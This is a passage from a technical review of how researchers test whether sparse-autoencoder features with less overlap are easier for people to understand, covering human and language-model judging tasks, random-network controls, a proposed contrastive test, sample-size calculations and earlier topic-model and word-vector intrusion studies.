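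Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, but the average score for random clicks depends on the heatmap. It is $0.75 - q/2$, which is 0.5 when $q$ is 0.5 but only 0.4 when $q$ is 0.7. A feature that fires in one small region has a high $q$ because a few bright pixels raise the mean above the values of most other pixels. Random clicks therefore score lower on such features, so this flaw cannot explain why models whose features fire in small regions scored higher in the study.

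Participants might also score well without studying the examples if they always click on the main object. Colin and colleagues chose the features that mattered most to a classifier's decision about each image, and many of these probably lie on the main object. The instructions warned participants that the feature need not concern the main object, but measuring how much they relied on this shortcut would require a control with uninformative examples.

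The heatmaps are also estimates. When Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks against heatmaps from a different method, the scores fell by 6 to 14 points. The six models stayed in broadly the same order (rank correlation 0.71), but with so few models that correlation is not statistically significant.

### Describing a feature in words

In the other task, participants write a short description of the feature and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The descriptions are used to compute two scores, plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is how well a description fits the nine images that activate the feature most. CLIP turns the description and a small crop from each image into vectors, and the score is the average cosine similarity between the description's vector and those of the crops. Agreement is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are, measured by the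 cosine similarity between the vectors a language model produces for them.

Low agreement suggests that the feature is ambiguous, while a confident description with low plausibility suggests that the participant has misread it. Agreement alone is not enough, because participants can all misread a feature in the same way.

Plausibility scores fall within a narrow range. Descriptions matched with images from other features average 0.19, and the six models' typical scores lie between 0.253 and 0.274. CLIP provides these scores and is also one of the six models being scored. Among the four large pretrained models, it ranks first when its own vectors provide the scores, but third when another model, BLIP, provides them. The two conventionally trained models score higher than the other four with every scorer Colin and colleagues tried.

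The scorer may be too coarse to distinguish similar features. Colin and colleagues use crops because precise descriptions don't score higher than vague ones on whole images. In their example, "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" score the same on whole images, but the second scores higher on crops. Similarly, "dog" may score almost as well as "poodle" for a poodle feature.

Pointing and describing gave similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.84 between pointing scores and plausibility across the six models, so the result is less likely to be due to the quirks of one task.

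### Confidence without accuracy

Asking people whether they understand a feature is easier than testing them, but it is unreliable. In Colin and colleagues' study, average confidence hardly differed between models, ranging from 3.38 to 3.68. Confidence was highest for the vision model DINOv2, yet DINOv2 came last in pointing and agreement and second to last in plausibility. Confidence correlated only weakly with plausibility (0.34) and agreement (0.30).

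People's confidence sometimes matches how well they understand a feature. Borowski and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation and found that participants were faster and more confident with natural images, which also helped them more. But someone who compares models or dictionaries, rather than explanations, by how clear their features feel could well choose the wrong one.

### Replacing people with an image-similarity model

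Human studies are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried to automate them. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) had a program do the forced-choice task. It picked whichever new image was more similar to one of the nine strongly activating images, according to a standard measure of visual similarity. This predicted people's choices only moderately well, and only for the early layers of the network. The best result was 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

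Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, improved on this with DreamSim, a similarity model tuned to human judgments. Let $\Delta_+$ be how much more the correct image resembles the strongly activating images than the weakly activating ones, on average, and let $\Delta_-$ be the same difference for the wrong image. The program's probability of choosing correctly is

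$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(\Delta_+ - \Delta_-)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $\alpha$ sets how decisive the program is. The Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) is the average of $p$ over 20 trials.

Anyone who reimplements the score should check the scale of $\alpha$, which the paper gives as 0.16. Since cosines lie between −1 and 1, the printed formula cannot exceed about 0.65 with that value, but Zimmermann and colleagues report scores of 0.99. They may have divided by $\alpha$ instead of multiplying.

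The score closely tracks human accuracy, with a correlation of 0.98 across models and 0.80 across individual units. Because the human scores were noisy, Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that even a perfect predictor would have reached only 0.82 across units. They also tested the score by giving 236 new participants the highest- and lowest-scoring units from two networks. People did best on the high-scoring units, worst on the low-scoring ones, and in between on random ones.

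However, the MIS predicts success at the forced choice. Its formula also compares each new image with the weakly activating images, so the program can use the same process of elimination as people. Close agreement with human accuracy does not remove this problem, because the human scores have it too.

### Language models as judges

For text, the usual substitute for testing people is an automated interpretability score. One language model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a description of the feature. A judge, often another language model, then uses the description to predict where the feature activates in new texts. In simulation, the judge predicts the feature's strength on every token. In detection, it only decides which texts activate the feature, and in fuzzing it decides whether the highlighted tokens are the ones that activate it.

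*Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a typical version of this test. For each of 100 neurons, GPT-4o-mini writes a description and then uses it to classify 20 new texts, 10 that activate the neuron and 10 that don't, so chance accuracy is 50%. The paper justifies the score by citing earlier work in which the score agreed closely with human assessments.

In *C²R*, a paper on a training penalty for SAEs, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked their automated judge against three human annotators. Each annotator did both tasks for 30 features, writing a description and then predicting which of 15 new texts would activate the feature. On average, each annotator's 450 predictions matched those of GPT-5-mini 97.3% of the time. The correlation between human and automated scores was lower, averaging 0.74 and ranging from 0.63 to 0.86 across annotators.

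The judge and the annotators agreed more often than their accuracy alone would explain. Features in the SAEs that the sample came from had an average automated score of about 92%. If the judge and the annotators were each right 92% of the time and made unrelated mistakes, they would agree on only about 85% of predictions. They must have made mostly the same mistakes, which is what a judge standing in for human annotators should do.

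But the predictions were mostly easy. In the paper's sample prompt, the feature is described as firing on words for round or circular shapes. Six of the 15 texts contain "round" or "circular". The other nine are about things like Facebook, a list of countries and stock trading, and none mentions a square or an oval. The only text that requires any thought is about the eleventh round of a racing series. The check therefore shows that GPT-5-mini and people agree when the wrong answers have nothing to do with the feature, but not that they would agree on finer distinctions.

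Language models can also take the intruder test without a written description of the feature. Paulo and Belrose found a rank correlation of 0.85 between Claude Sonnet 3.5's accuracy and their own across the 56 features. The humans were somewhat more accurate than the model on most features, which suggests that the model was not relying on patterns too obscure for people. The choice of model matters, since the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B found only 27% of the intruders. Checking only whether a feature's texts have similar vectors takes less compute, but the results had a correlation of just 0.48 with human accuracy.

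Automated judges can do better than people. Chiaburu and colleagues compared a language model with human users on two features of a vision SAE. The model was better at describing the features and predicting their strength, although it worked from captions instead of the images. Two features are too few for a general conclusion, but where a judge outperforms people, a feature may score highly even though people don't understand it.

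### High scores for untrained networks

A feature can score well even when the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. They scored 100 features per SAE by fuzzing. For the largest model, features from the trained and random versions scored similarly. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so that a token no longer had a consistent representation, and the scores fell to near chance.

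The likely reason is that random weights preserve much of the structure of the text. A given word still produces a recognisable pattern of activity, and an SAE can learn a feature that fires on that word. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained models but tended to stay low in random models, meaning that many of their features fired on only one or a few tokens.

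The scores can still measure whether people understand a feature, although this finding is sometimes read as proof that they are worthless. A feature that fires only on the word "poodle" is easy to understand, so a high score for it is correct, whatever network it came from. The finding does undermine the use of a high score as evidence that the SAE has found something the network learned. Heap and colleagues make this narrower claim, and say that SAEs may still capture more from trained models than from random ones.

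However, Trenton Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that automated scores did distinguish trained single-layer transformers from random ones, and Heap and colleagues also saw a larger gap between trained and random scores in their smaller models. SAEs also recovered much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing networks than from untrained ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is different because its concepts are already sparse in the input, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, may not be.

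Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the network. They froze the encoder or the decoder at its random starting values, or let the decoder directions move only slightly. These restricted SAEs had an automated score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. The last restriction is looser than it sounds, because the decoder directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting values, which still allows a learned component of 0.6. Even with a completely frozen decoder, the encoder can still learn where each feature fires, and the judge is given only that information. An automated score can therefore stay high while the decoder directions, from which most overlap measures are calculated, are largely random.

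### Confusion between similar features

All these tasks test one feature at a time, and the wrong options usually have little to do with it. But overlap is supposed to do harm by making readers mistake one feature for another. A reader who has never had to choose between two similar features may pass every test and still mix them up.

Suppose a reader sees several texts on which the poodle feature fires and concludes that it represents dogs. A typical test then asks the reader to tell 10 new poodle texts from 10 random ones. If 1% of random texts mention some other dog, the reader's expected accuracy is 99.5%. The same reader would also label the dog feature "dogs" and score highly on it, so both features would count as understood even though the reader cannot tell them apart.

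Paulo and Belrose's test comes closer, because each intruder activates some other feature of the SAE. But they do not choose that feature for its similarity to the one they are testing. If 10 features in a dictionary of 10,000 are easy to confuse with the target, a randomly chosen feature would be one of those 10 only about once in a thousand trials.

Klindt and colleagues made the forced choice harder by using new images that activate the feature less strongly, and accuracy fell. The harder task tests whether a person's idea of a feature holds for weaker examples, but not whether they can distinguish the feature from its neighbours.

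### A contrastive test

A better test takes its wrong answers from the features nearest to the target:

1. Choose a target feature and find its nearest neighbour in the dictionary.
2. Collect texts on which only the target fires and texts on which only the neighbour fires, matched for length and for how strongly the feature fires.
3. Show a participant several examples of the target, without examples of the neighbour.
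4. Present one new text of each kind, with the tokens highlighted on which its own feature fires, and ask which one activates the target.
5. Mix in trials whose wrong answers come from randomly chosen features, with the same matching.

The useful result is the difference between the two kinds of trial:

$$\text{confusion} = \text{accuracy with random features} - \text{accuracy with neighbours}$$

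For the poodle feature, with dog as its neighbour, three readers would score as follows:

| What the reader thinks the feature represents | Random features | Neighbour | Confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| poodles | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| dogs | 100% | 50% | 50 points |
| no idea | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The last row shows why both accuracies should appear alongside the difference. If nobody understands a feature, participants guess on every trial, so the feature produces no confusion.

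The test would also detect absorption, such as when the dog feature stops firing on poodles. A reader who labels that feature "dogs" would do perfectly against random features but could only guess between a terrier text and a poodle text.

Two features' directions can overlap heavily without confusing people. The chess and dog directions overlap, but anyone who has seen a few chess texts will not choose a text about dogs. The test can therefore distinguish overlap that misleads people from overlap that doesn't.

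Which feature counts as "nearest" depends on the claim. Jin and colleagues define a feature's nearest neighbour as the one with the highest decoder cosine, which suits a claim about directional overlap. They search only within random blocks of features during training to save computation, but a test should search the whole dictionary. For a claim about descriptions, the wrong answers could come from features with the same label, such as several features in one layer that annotators all called "plural nouns".

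Some pairs of features cannot be used to test understanding of both. Before absorption, for example, the poodle feature never fires without the dog feature, so the pair can test whether people understand the first but not the second. Exact duplicates, which Jaccard overlap identifies, allow no trials at all, and omitting them without saying so would make a redundant dictionary look clearer than it is.

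Participants might also find the right answer by elimination, as they did in the forced choice. Leaving out examples of the neighbour makes this harder, and including some trials with uninformative examples of the target would show how often participants still do so.

A language model could take the contrastive test in place of people, but researchers would need to check its answers against human answers on this test specifically. A model that agrees with people on easy texts may still disagree with them on harder choices, such as between a terrier and a poodle.

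## Designing a test of whether overlap tracks understanding

To find out whether overlap predicts understanding, a researcher has to measure both for the same features and check whether they vary together. What the result means depends on five decisions, which the researcher should make in this order and before collecting data:

1. the claim
2. the kind of overlap, including its formula and baseline
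3. the unit of analysis, which may be a feature, a pair of features, a dictionary or a model
4. the human task
5. the result that would count against the proxy

Each claim calls for its own combination:

| Claim | Overlap | Unit | Task | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A feature is easier to understand if it overlaps less | cosine with its nearest neighbour | feature | contrastive test | accuracy is the same at high and low overlap |
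| People confuse features that overlap | cosine or Jaccard overlap of the two | pair | contrastive test | close pairs cause no more confusion than distant ones |
| A dictionary with less overlap is easier to understand as a whole | mean nearest-neighbour cosine, compared with random directions | dictionary | recognising a text from its list of active features | people do equally well with both kinds of dictionary |
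| A feature is easier to edit if it overlaps less | decoder cosine | feature | none, since the outcome is the network's behaviour | side effects are the same at high and low overlap |

A hundred features form 4,950 pairs, but these are not independent observations, because each feature belongs to 99 of them. One remedy is to shuffle the features' identities in the table of confusion scores many times, keep the table of cosines fixed, and count how often the shuffled data give a correlation as strong as the real one.

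The fifth decision is how weak a correlation would make the proxy useless. The researcher has to make it in advance, because a correlation that isn't statistically significant does not by itself count against the proxy. If 85 features show a correlation of exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval still runs from about −0.21 to 0.21. With 783 features it runs from about −0.07 to 0.07, which would rule out all but a very weak relation.

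How strong the correlation needs to be depends on what the proxy is for. If overlap and understanding are roughly normally distributed and have a correlation of −0.3, the feature with less overlap is the better understood one in about 60% of random pairs. The figure is 53% at −0.1 and reaches 75% only at about −0.7. A weak correlation may interest a theorist but is little help to someone choosing between two features.

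### Why a correlation across models is not enough

Suppose three dictionaries have three features each, with these overlaps and human accuracies:

| Dictionary | Overlap of its features | Accuracy on its features | Average overlap | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 80%, 85%, 90% | 0.2 | 85% |
| B | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 60%, 65%, 70% | 0.5 | 65% |
| C | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 40%, 45%, 50% | 0.8 | 45% |

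Across the dictionaries, average overlap and average ease of understanding have a correlation of −1, so the dictionary with the least overlap is the easiest to understand. Within each dictionary, however, the correlation is +1, so the feature with the least overlap is the hardest to understand. Likewise, a relation between features in one dictionary doesn't show which of two dictionaries is better.

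A milder version of this occurred in real data. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, studied SAEs trained on a model that predicts protein structure. Their proxy was stability, which is how closely a feature's decoder direction recurs in SAEs trained from other random seeds. In each layer, they took the feature that best detected each of a set of known biological concepts. Among these 735 features, stability had a rank correlation of 0.51 with detection accuracy, but within a single type of concept the correlation was only 0.09 to 0.19. Most of the pooled correlation came from differences between types. Features for particular amino acids were both accurate and stable, while features for biological functions were neither.

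Studies that compare models also have very few observations. With six models, a study has an 80% chance of a significant result (80% power) only if the true correlation is at least about 0.92. Colin and colleagues, who compared six vision models, caution that having so few limits their statistical power and makes it hard to separate properties that vary together.

### Firing rate and other confounders

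A confounder is something that affects both overlap and understanding, and so makes them vary together even if neither affects the other. Suppose overlap has a correlation of −0.3 with understanding. Suppose also that firing rate has a correlation of 0.6 with overlap and −0.5 with understanding. The correlation between overlap ($o$) and understanding ($u$) after adjusting for firing rate ($f$) is

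$$r_{ou \cdot f} = \frac{r_{ou} - r_{of}\,r_{uf}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{of}^2)(1-r_{uf}^2)}} = \frac{-0.3 - (0.6)(-0.5)}{\sqrt{(0.64)(0.75)}} = 0$$

In this case firing rate accounts for the whole relation.

A feature's firing rate can also distort its score. The automated test in *SAEBench* (2025) gives the judge 14 texts: the two that activate the feature most strongly, two sampled with weighting by activation strength, and ten chosen at random. A judge that always answered "does not fire" would be right on ten of the 14 texts (71%) for a rare feature, but on only about eight (57%) for a feature that fires on a fifth of all texts. Using equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts removes this problem.

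Researchers usually control for firing rate by comparing features within narrow bands of it, but the results can depend on how they draw the bands. Jedryszek and Crook looked at features between the 20th and 60th percentiles of firing rate. Selecting the stable ones raised the share that matched a known concept by a factor of 1.97 when they computed percentiles across all layers together, and by 1.72 when they computed them separately for each layer. For their language-model test, they chose the band after they had found no effect with an earlier sampling design. It is safer to fix such choices in advance. Dropping the most frequent features is also worth reporting, since some of them have clear roles. Colin and colleagues excluded features that fired on more than 10% of patches, which removed about 7 to 90 candidates per model.

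Activation strength matters because interference from a neighbour distorts a weak reading more than a strong one. It also affects the human score. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), automated scores were significantly lower on random fragments of text than on a mixture that included the strongest examples. The drop varies between features. Paulo and Belrose found that accuracy on the clearest features stayed above 75% even for weak activations. They drew all the examples in a trial from the same tenth of a feature's range, a method that also suits a study of overlap.

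Raw feature strengths are not comparable across dictionaries unless each dictionary fixes the length of its decoder directions. As *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out, doubling the length of a decoder direction and halving the feature's strength leaves the reconstruction unchanged. A strength of 1 can therefore mean different things in two SAEs. Editing experiments have the same problem, because adding 1 to a feature may be a small change in one dictionary and a large one in another.

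Concreteness is harder to measure. People will probably find a feature for poodles easier to understand than one for polite disagreement, however much either overlaps with others. Researchers could ask a separate group of people, who don't know the overlap values, to rate how concrete each feature's description is. For text, they could also make a rough automatic check by measuring how widely a feature's activity is spread over different tokens. Heap and colleagues used this measure to identify features that fire on a single word. When comparing models, researchers can also keep the subject matter similar. Colin and colleagues used the same 559 images for all six models and tested the three features that mattered most to each model's decision on each image.

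Dictionary width and the number of active features affect both overlap and interpretability scores. Pooling SAEs of different widths can change a correlation considerably. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* reports that SAEs that accounted for more of the network's activity had less monosemantic features. The correlation was −0.66 over all SAEs but −0.88 among those with about 4,000 dictionary entries. The simplest solution is to study features within one SAE, where both settings are constant, then repeat this in several SAEs and average the correlations.

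If the claim is about whole models or dictionaries, matched comparisons can rule out other explanations. *Sparse Transformer* reports an automated score of 0.866 for a language model that allows only a few active neurons at a time. An ordinary model of the same width scored 0.667, and one with the same prediction error scored 0.605, so neither width nor prediction error alone can explain the advantage.

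Researchers should not adjust for the consequences of overlap. If similar directions cause people to give two features the same label, adjusting for shared labels would hide the effect researchers are looking for.

### What overlap adds to a simpler measure

Even a real correlation is of little practical use if a simpler measure predicts understanding equally well. Jedryszek and Crook compared stability with a simpler measure, the share of a feature's firings that fall on its most common amino acid. They gave a language model an intruder test on 141 features, and 17 passed. Stability picked out the passing features far better than chance, but the simpler measure ranked the features better (average precision of 0.77, compared with 0.40 for stability). Adding stability to a prediction based on the simpler measure did not significantly improve the prediction ($p = 0.06$).

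That result comes from only 17 passing features, so it doesn't show that stability adds nothing. Jedryszek and Crook also thought of the simpler measure after seeing how the judge behaved on the same features, so they call the comparison exploratory. The procedure is still the right one for testing overlap. A researcher would first predict understanding from firing rate alone, then add overlap and check whether the prediction improves on features not used to fit it.

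The simpler measure did well partly because of the task. A rule based only on which amino acids were highlighted found the intruder in 36.3% of trials, slightly more than the language model's 34.3%. Jedryszek and Crook recommend choosing intruders whose highlighted amino acids match those in the real examples. For text, if a feature fires on "bank" only near rivers, the intruders would need to include texts about money with "bank" highlighted.

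### Comparison dictionaries

A comparison dictionary keeps some properties of the real one and destroys others. Three kinds are useful:

| Comparison | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | number of entries and dimensions | the directions |
| Rotated dictionary | every cosine between entries | the inputs on which entries fire |
| Shuffled activations | cosines, firing rates and strengths | the link between features and texts |

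Random directions provide a baseline for overlap, but a network's activations usually vary much more in some directions than in others. Korznikov and colleagues therefore tried two versions. One draws directions evenly from the whole space, and the other draws them from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations. The second version has more overlap. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ are the variances of the activations along their principal axes, the root-mean-square cosine between two such directions is approximately

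$$\frac{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}}{\sum_i \lambda_i} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\text{PR}(\lambda)}}$$

where PR is the participation ratio. If activations with 2,304 dimensions effectively vary in only 100, the baseline is 0.1 instead of 0.021. A trained dictionary with an average of 0.08 would look crowded by the first standard and well spread by the second.

A random direction can be meaningful to people because it can, by chance, pick out texts that have something in common. When Korznikov and colleagues froze an SAE's encoder at random values, roughly 30% of its features still had an automated score above 0.7.

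In the second comparison, a researcher rotates every encoder and decoder direction in the same way but leaves the activations alone, then adjusts the thresholds so that each feature fires as often as before. This extends the earlier rotation of chess and poodle to a whole dictionary. The cosines between directions stay the same, so any difference in how well people understand the two dictionaries must come from something other than directional overlap.

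The third comparison reassigns the features' strengths to different texts. The features should then mean nothing, so participants should perform at chance. If they do better, the task itself reveals the answer. Using the same shuffle for all features also keeps support overlap the same, because features that fired together still do. Shuffling each feature separately would reduce shared firing to chance.

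A comparison has to change what the researcher intends it to change. Gupta and Kumar score how separate a neuron's clusters are. They report that this score perfectly distinguished real neurons from rotated data in one layer, but such a rotation cannot change the clusters. Either their program did something other than what they describe, or the reported result is wrong. Computing the score on a few examples before and after the rotation would have revealed the problem.

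### Changing overlap by training

Training some SAEs with a penalty on overlap and others without it gives stronger evidence than a correlation within an existing dictionary. In an existing dictionary, something unknown may cause certain features both to overlap and to be hard to understand. In the experiment, the penalty determines which dictionaries have less overlap, so any difference in understanding beyond chance must come from the penalty.

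However, a penalty can affect understanding for reasons other than overlap. It may worsen reconstruction, change how many features are active, or leave more features dead, so that they never fire. It can also change which concepts the SAE learns. An SAE can reduce the overlap between poodle and dog by dropping the poodle feature, and people may then do better because the test contains fewer fine distinctions.

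*Beyond the Hard Budget* shows a reasonable way to limit one of these side effects. For sparsity penalties, it chooses the strength that most improves the MonoSemanticity Score on validation data while keeping reconstruction close to the baseline, and it reports the number of dead neurons. Choosing the strength by the score favours penalties that suit that score, so a test with people would be an independent check. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* recommends reporting reconstruction, sparsity, the ability to tell concepts apart and the effect on the network's performance separately. A combined score could hide a loss in one of them.

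Further conditions help separate the effect of overlap from the side effects of a penalty. Researchers can vary the penalty's strength to see whether understanding rises steadily as overlap falls. A penalty that raises overlap should reduce understanding if the two are linked. A penalty on something unrelated to overlap shows how much the results change when training has any extra constraint.

The unit of analysis is now the trained SAE, however many features people judge in each, so an experiment with one SAE per condition cannot distinguish the penalty's effect from variation between seeds. If the penalty shifts the average human score by one standard deviation of the scores across seeds, detecting it with 80% power takes about 17 SAEs with the penalty and 17 without. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one GPU for each SAE, so 34 would take around 400 GPU-hours.

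### How many features a study needs

For a correlation across features, the number needed to detect a true correlation $r$ with 80% power at the 5% significance level is approximately

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\operatorname{artanh}(r)}\right)^2 + 3$$

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. This assumes that the human score is exact. In practice, part of the variation in scores is noise. Reliability is the share that reflects real differences between features, and a score with reliability $R$ shrinks the correlation to $r\sqrt{R}$. Cosines between decoder directions have no such noise, because a computer calculates them exactly from the dictionary.

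| True correlation | Features needed with an exact score | Correlation observed at reliability 0.5 | Features needed at reliability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 85 | 0.21 | 173 |
| 0.2 | 194 | 0.14 | 391 |
| 0.1 | 783 | 0.07 | 1,568 |

The sign of the correlation makes no difference to these numbers.

A reliability of 0.5 is realistic for a human study. With 15 trials per feature, each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. If the features' true accuracies also have a standard deviation of 12 points, half of the variance in measured accuracy is noise. The confusion score from the contrastive test is the difference between two accuracies, so its standard error is larger, about 17 points with 15 trials of each kind.

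Automated scores can be much less reliable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same features repeatedly, using different random samples of the texts that activate them. The reliability of detection scores was 0.18 for SAEs on one language model and 0.07 on another. At those reliabilities, detecting a true correlation of 0.3 would take about 490 features on the first model and 1,230 on the second. For simulation scores, reliability was indistinguishable from zero on one model and slightly negative on the other, so adding features would hardly help.

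Average scores can look steady even when the scores of individual features are not. In the same study, the average detection score on one model stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections. The low reliabilities may partly reflect which features were chosen, since reliability falls when all the features in a sample are about equally clear. Averaging over five draws would raise a reliability of 0.18 to about 0.52 if the errors are independent.

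### More features or more trials per feature

Participants' time is limited, so researchers have to choose between testing many features briefly and testing a few thoroughly. Colin and colleagues ran a pilot on 80 neurons of the vision model DINOv2 to decide. They drew 200 resamples for each of several smaller designs and measured how much the model's average score varied:

| Design | Standard deviation of the average score |
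|---|---|
| 10 neurons, all their data | 0.0291 |
| 30 neurons, all their data | 0.0142 |
| 60 neurons, all their data | 0.0057 |
| 1 image and 1 trial per neuron | 0.0376 |
| 1 image and 3 trials per neuron | 0.0278 |
| 10 images and 1 trial per neuron | 0.0083 |

They concluded that testing more features matters more than repeating trials, and designed their main study accordingly. The figures support this less than they appear to, because 60 neurons are three quarters of the 80, so their average can hardly differ from the full average. Judging by the result for 10 neurons, the average of 60 newly chosen neurons would have a standard deviation of about 0.012, twice the value in the table. The comparison also doesn't hold the number of judgments fixed across designs.

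The conclusion is nevertheless right, for a simpler reason. With $n$ features and $k$ trials each, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{s^2}{n} + \frac{e^2}{nk}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the features' true scores and $e$ is the noise in one trial. The second term depends only on the total number of trials, $nk$. For a given total, only more features can reduce the first term.

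The pilot concerned a model's average score, but the same holds for a correlation across features. If 15 trials give a reliability of 0.5, detecting a true correlation of 0.3 takes:

| Trials per feature | Reliability | Features | Total trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 1,394 | 1,394 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 347 | 1,735 |
| 15 | 0.50 | 173 | 2,595 |
| 30 | 0.67 | 129 | 3,870 |

One trial per feature needs the fewest trials in total, but the approximation is rough when each score is either right or wrong. It also provides almost no information about any particular feature. About five trials per feature is a reasonable compromise for someone who also wants to know which features cause trouble.

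### A checklist for published claims

These questions apply to any published claim that less overlap makes features easier to understand:

- Which kind of overlap did the researchers measure, and did they compare features, dictionaries or models?
- What baseline did they use for overlap, and does it match the dictionary's width and the shape of the activations?
- Did people judge the features, or did a language model? If a model did, did anyone check it against people on the same task?
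- Did the wrong answers come from random features or from the target's nearest neighbours?
- How did the study deal with firing rate, activation strength, concreteness, dictionary width and the number of active features?
- How much better does overlap predict understanding than firing rate alone?

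## What human studies of topics, word vectors, rules and image generators found

Researchers in four older fields tested people on representations that differed in overlap, or in something close to it. None of these studies varied overlap and kept everything else fixed. Some of their results are awkward for the assumption that less overlap is better, because the representation people understood best was the one with more of it. Overlap also means something different in each field:

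| Field | What counts as a feature | What overlap amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Topic models | a topic | two topics favour the same words or occur in the same documents |
| Word vectors | one dimension of the vector | two dimensions are non-zero for the same words |
| If-then rules | a rule | two rules cover the same cases |
| Image generators | an adjustable dimension | two dimensions change the same property of the image |

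### Topic models

A topic model describes each document as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a list of word probabilities. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, asked whether the models that predict text best also have the most understandable topics. They fitted three models to 8,447 New York Times articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, with 50, 100 or 150 topics. Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) treats the topics in a document as nearly independent. The correlated topic model (CTM) lets some topics tend to occur together. The third model, pLSI, makes no assumption about the mixture.

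Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, then took the word intrusion test. Each question showed a topic's five most probable words and an intruder that was improbable in that topic but probable in another. Eight workers answered each question, and a random guess would be right one time in six. In a topic of mostly political words, seven of the eight chose "taxis", which was one of the topic's five most probable words, not the intruder.

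LDA's topics did best in most conditions and the CTM's did worst, although the CTM usually predicted new documents better. With 150 topics on Wikipedia, the words of an unseen document had an average rank of 852 in the CTM's predictions and 930 in LDA's (lower is better). In a second task, workers picked which of four topics didn't belong to a document. Chang and colleagues concluded that models that predict better often have less interpretable topics.

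The topics people understood least came from the CTM, the model that allowed topics to occur together. This is consistent with the single-feature claim, but Chang and colleagues suggest that the intruder may come from a topic closely correlated with the one shown. If a topic about dogs gets an intruder from a topic about horses, "stable" may not look out of place. Workers who judged the CTM would then sometimes have taken a harder test, similar to the contrastive test described earlier, while workers who judged LDA took the ordinary one. The study also didn't measure how much topics overlapped. It only compared models that make different assumptions.

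Later researchers did measure how distinct topics are. Topic diversity is the number of different words among the top words of all topics (usually the top 25 of each), divided by the total number of places on those lists. Exclusivity applies to a single word. If $\beta_{kv}$ is the probability of word $v$ in topic $k$, the word's exclusivity to that topic is

$$E_{kv} = \frac{\beta_{kv}}{\sum_j \beta_{jv}}$$

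FREX, short for frequency and exclusivity, combines a word's probability in a topic with its exclusivity to that topic. It converts both to ranks between 0 and 1 and takes their harmonic mean, often with unequal weights. For example, in a topic about pets, "food" might rank above 90% of words by probability but only 50% by exclusivity, because cookery topics use it too. "Kennel" might rank above 70% by probability and 90% by exclusivity. With equal weights, "food" scores 0.64 and "kennel" 0.79, so "kennel" appears above "food" in the list shown to readers.

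Ordering words by FREX may well make a topic easier to name, but it changes only the display, so the topics and the overlap between them stay the same. Diversity does not detect incoherent topics. Swapping half the words between two clear topics, such as "poodle, kennel, leash, terrier" and "bishop, pawn, knight, rook", leaves diversity at 1, although neither new list means anything. Diversity can detect duplicate topics, which the intrusion test misses because each copy of a clear topic passes. It is therefore a measure for the whole-dictionary claim and gives almost no information about single topics.

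Only experiments can show whether such scores track human judgment, and the results for a better-established score, automated coherence, are not encouraging. Automated coherence estimates how well a topic's words belong together from how often they occur together in a reference collection. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) point out in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* that researchers developed it for classical topic models and then relied on it for neural ones without checking it against human judgment. They compared one classical and two neural models on two datasets, using word intrusion and direct ratings of topics. The automated scores favored one model where the human results did not. The study didn't test diversity or exclusivity, but coherence is at least meant to capture what readers notice.

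### Sparse word vectors

A word vector represents a word as a list of numbers, typically a few hundred. In ordinary "dense" vectors, nearly all the numbers are non-zero, so each dimension has almost the whole vocabulary as its support. Brian Murphy and two colleagues proposed sparse, non-negative vectors in 2012 and tested them by word intrusion, and several groups followed them.

Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, converted four sets of dense word vectors into much longer sparse ones. For example, 300-dimensional vectors became 3,000-dimensional vectors in which more than 90% of the values were zero. They took the 25 dimensions with the highest variance from each dense set and each sparse set, which gave 100 intrusion questions for each type. Three judges answered all the questions, and because each question had five words, guessing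 would give 20% accuracy.

| Vectors | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 61% | 53% | 56% | 57% |
| Sparse | 71% | 70% | 72% | 71% |

(The text of the paper gives the rise from 57% to 71% as a rise in agreement between judges. Agreement actually rose from 70% to 77%.)

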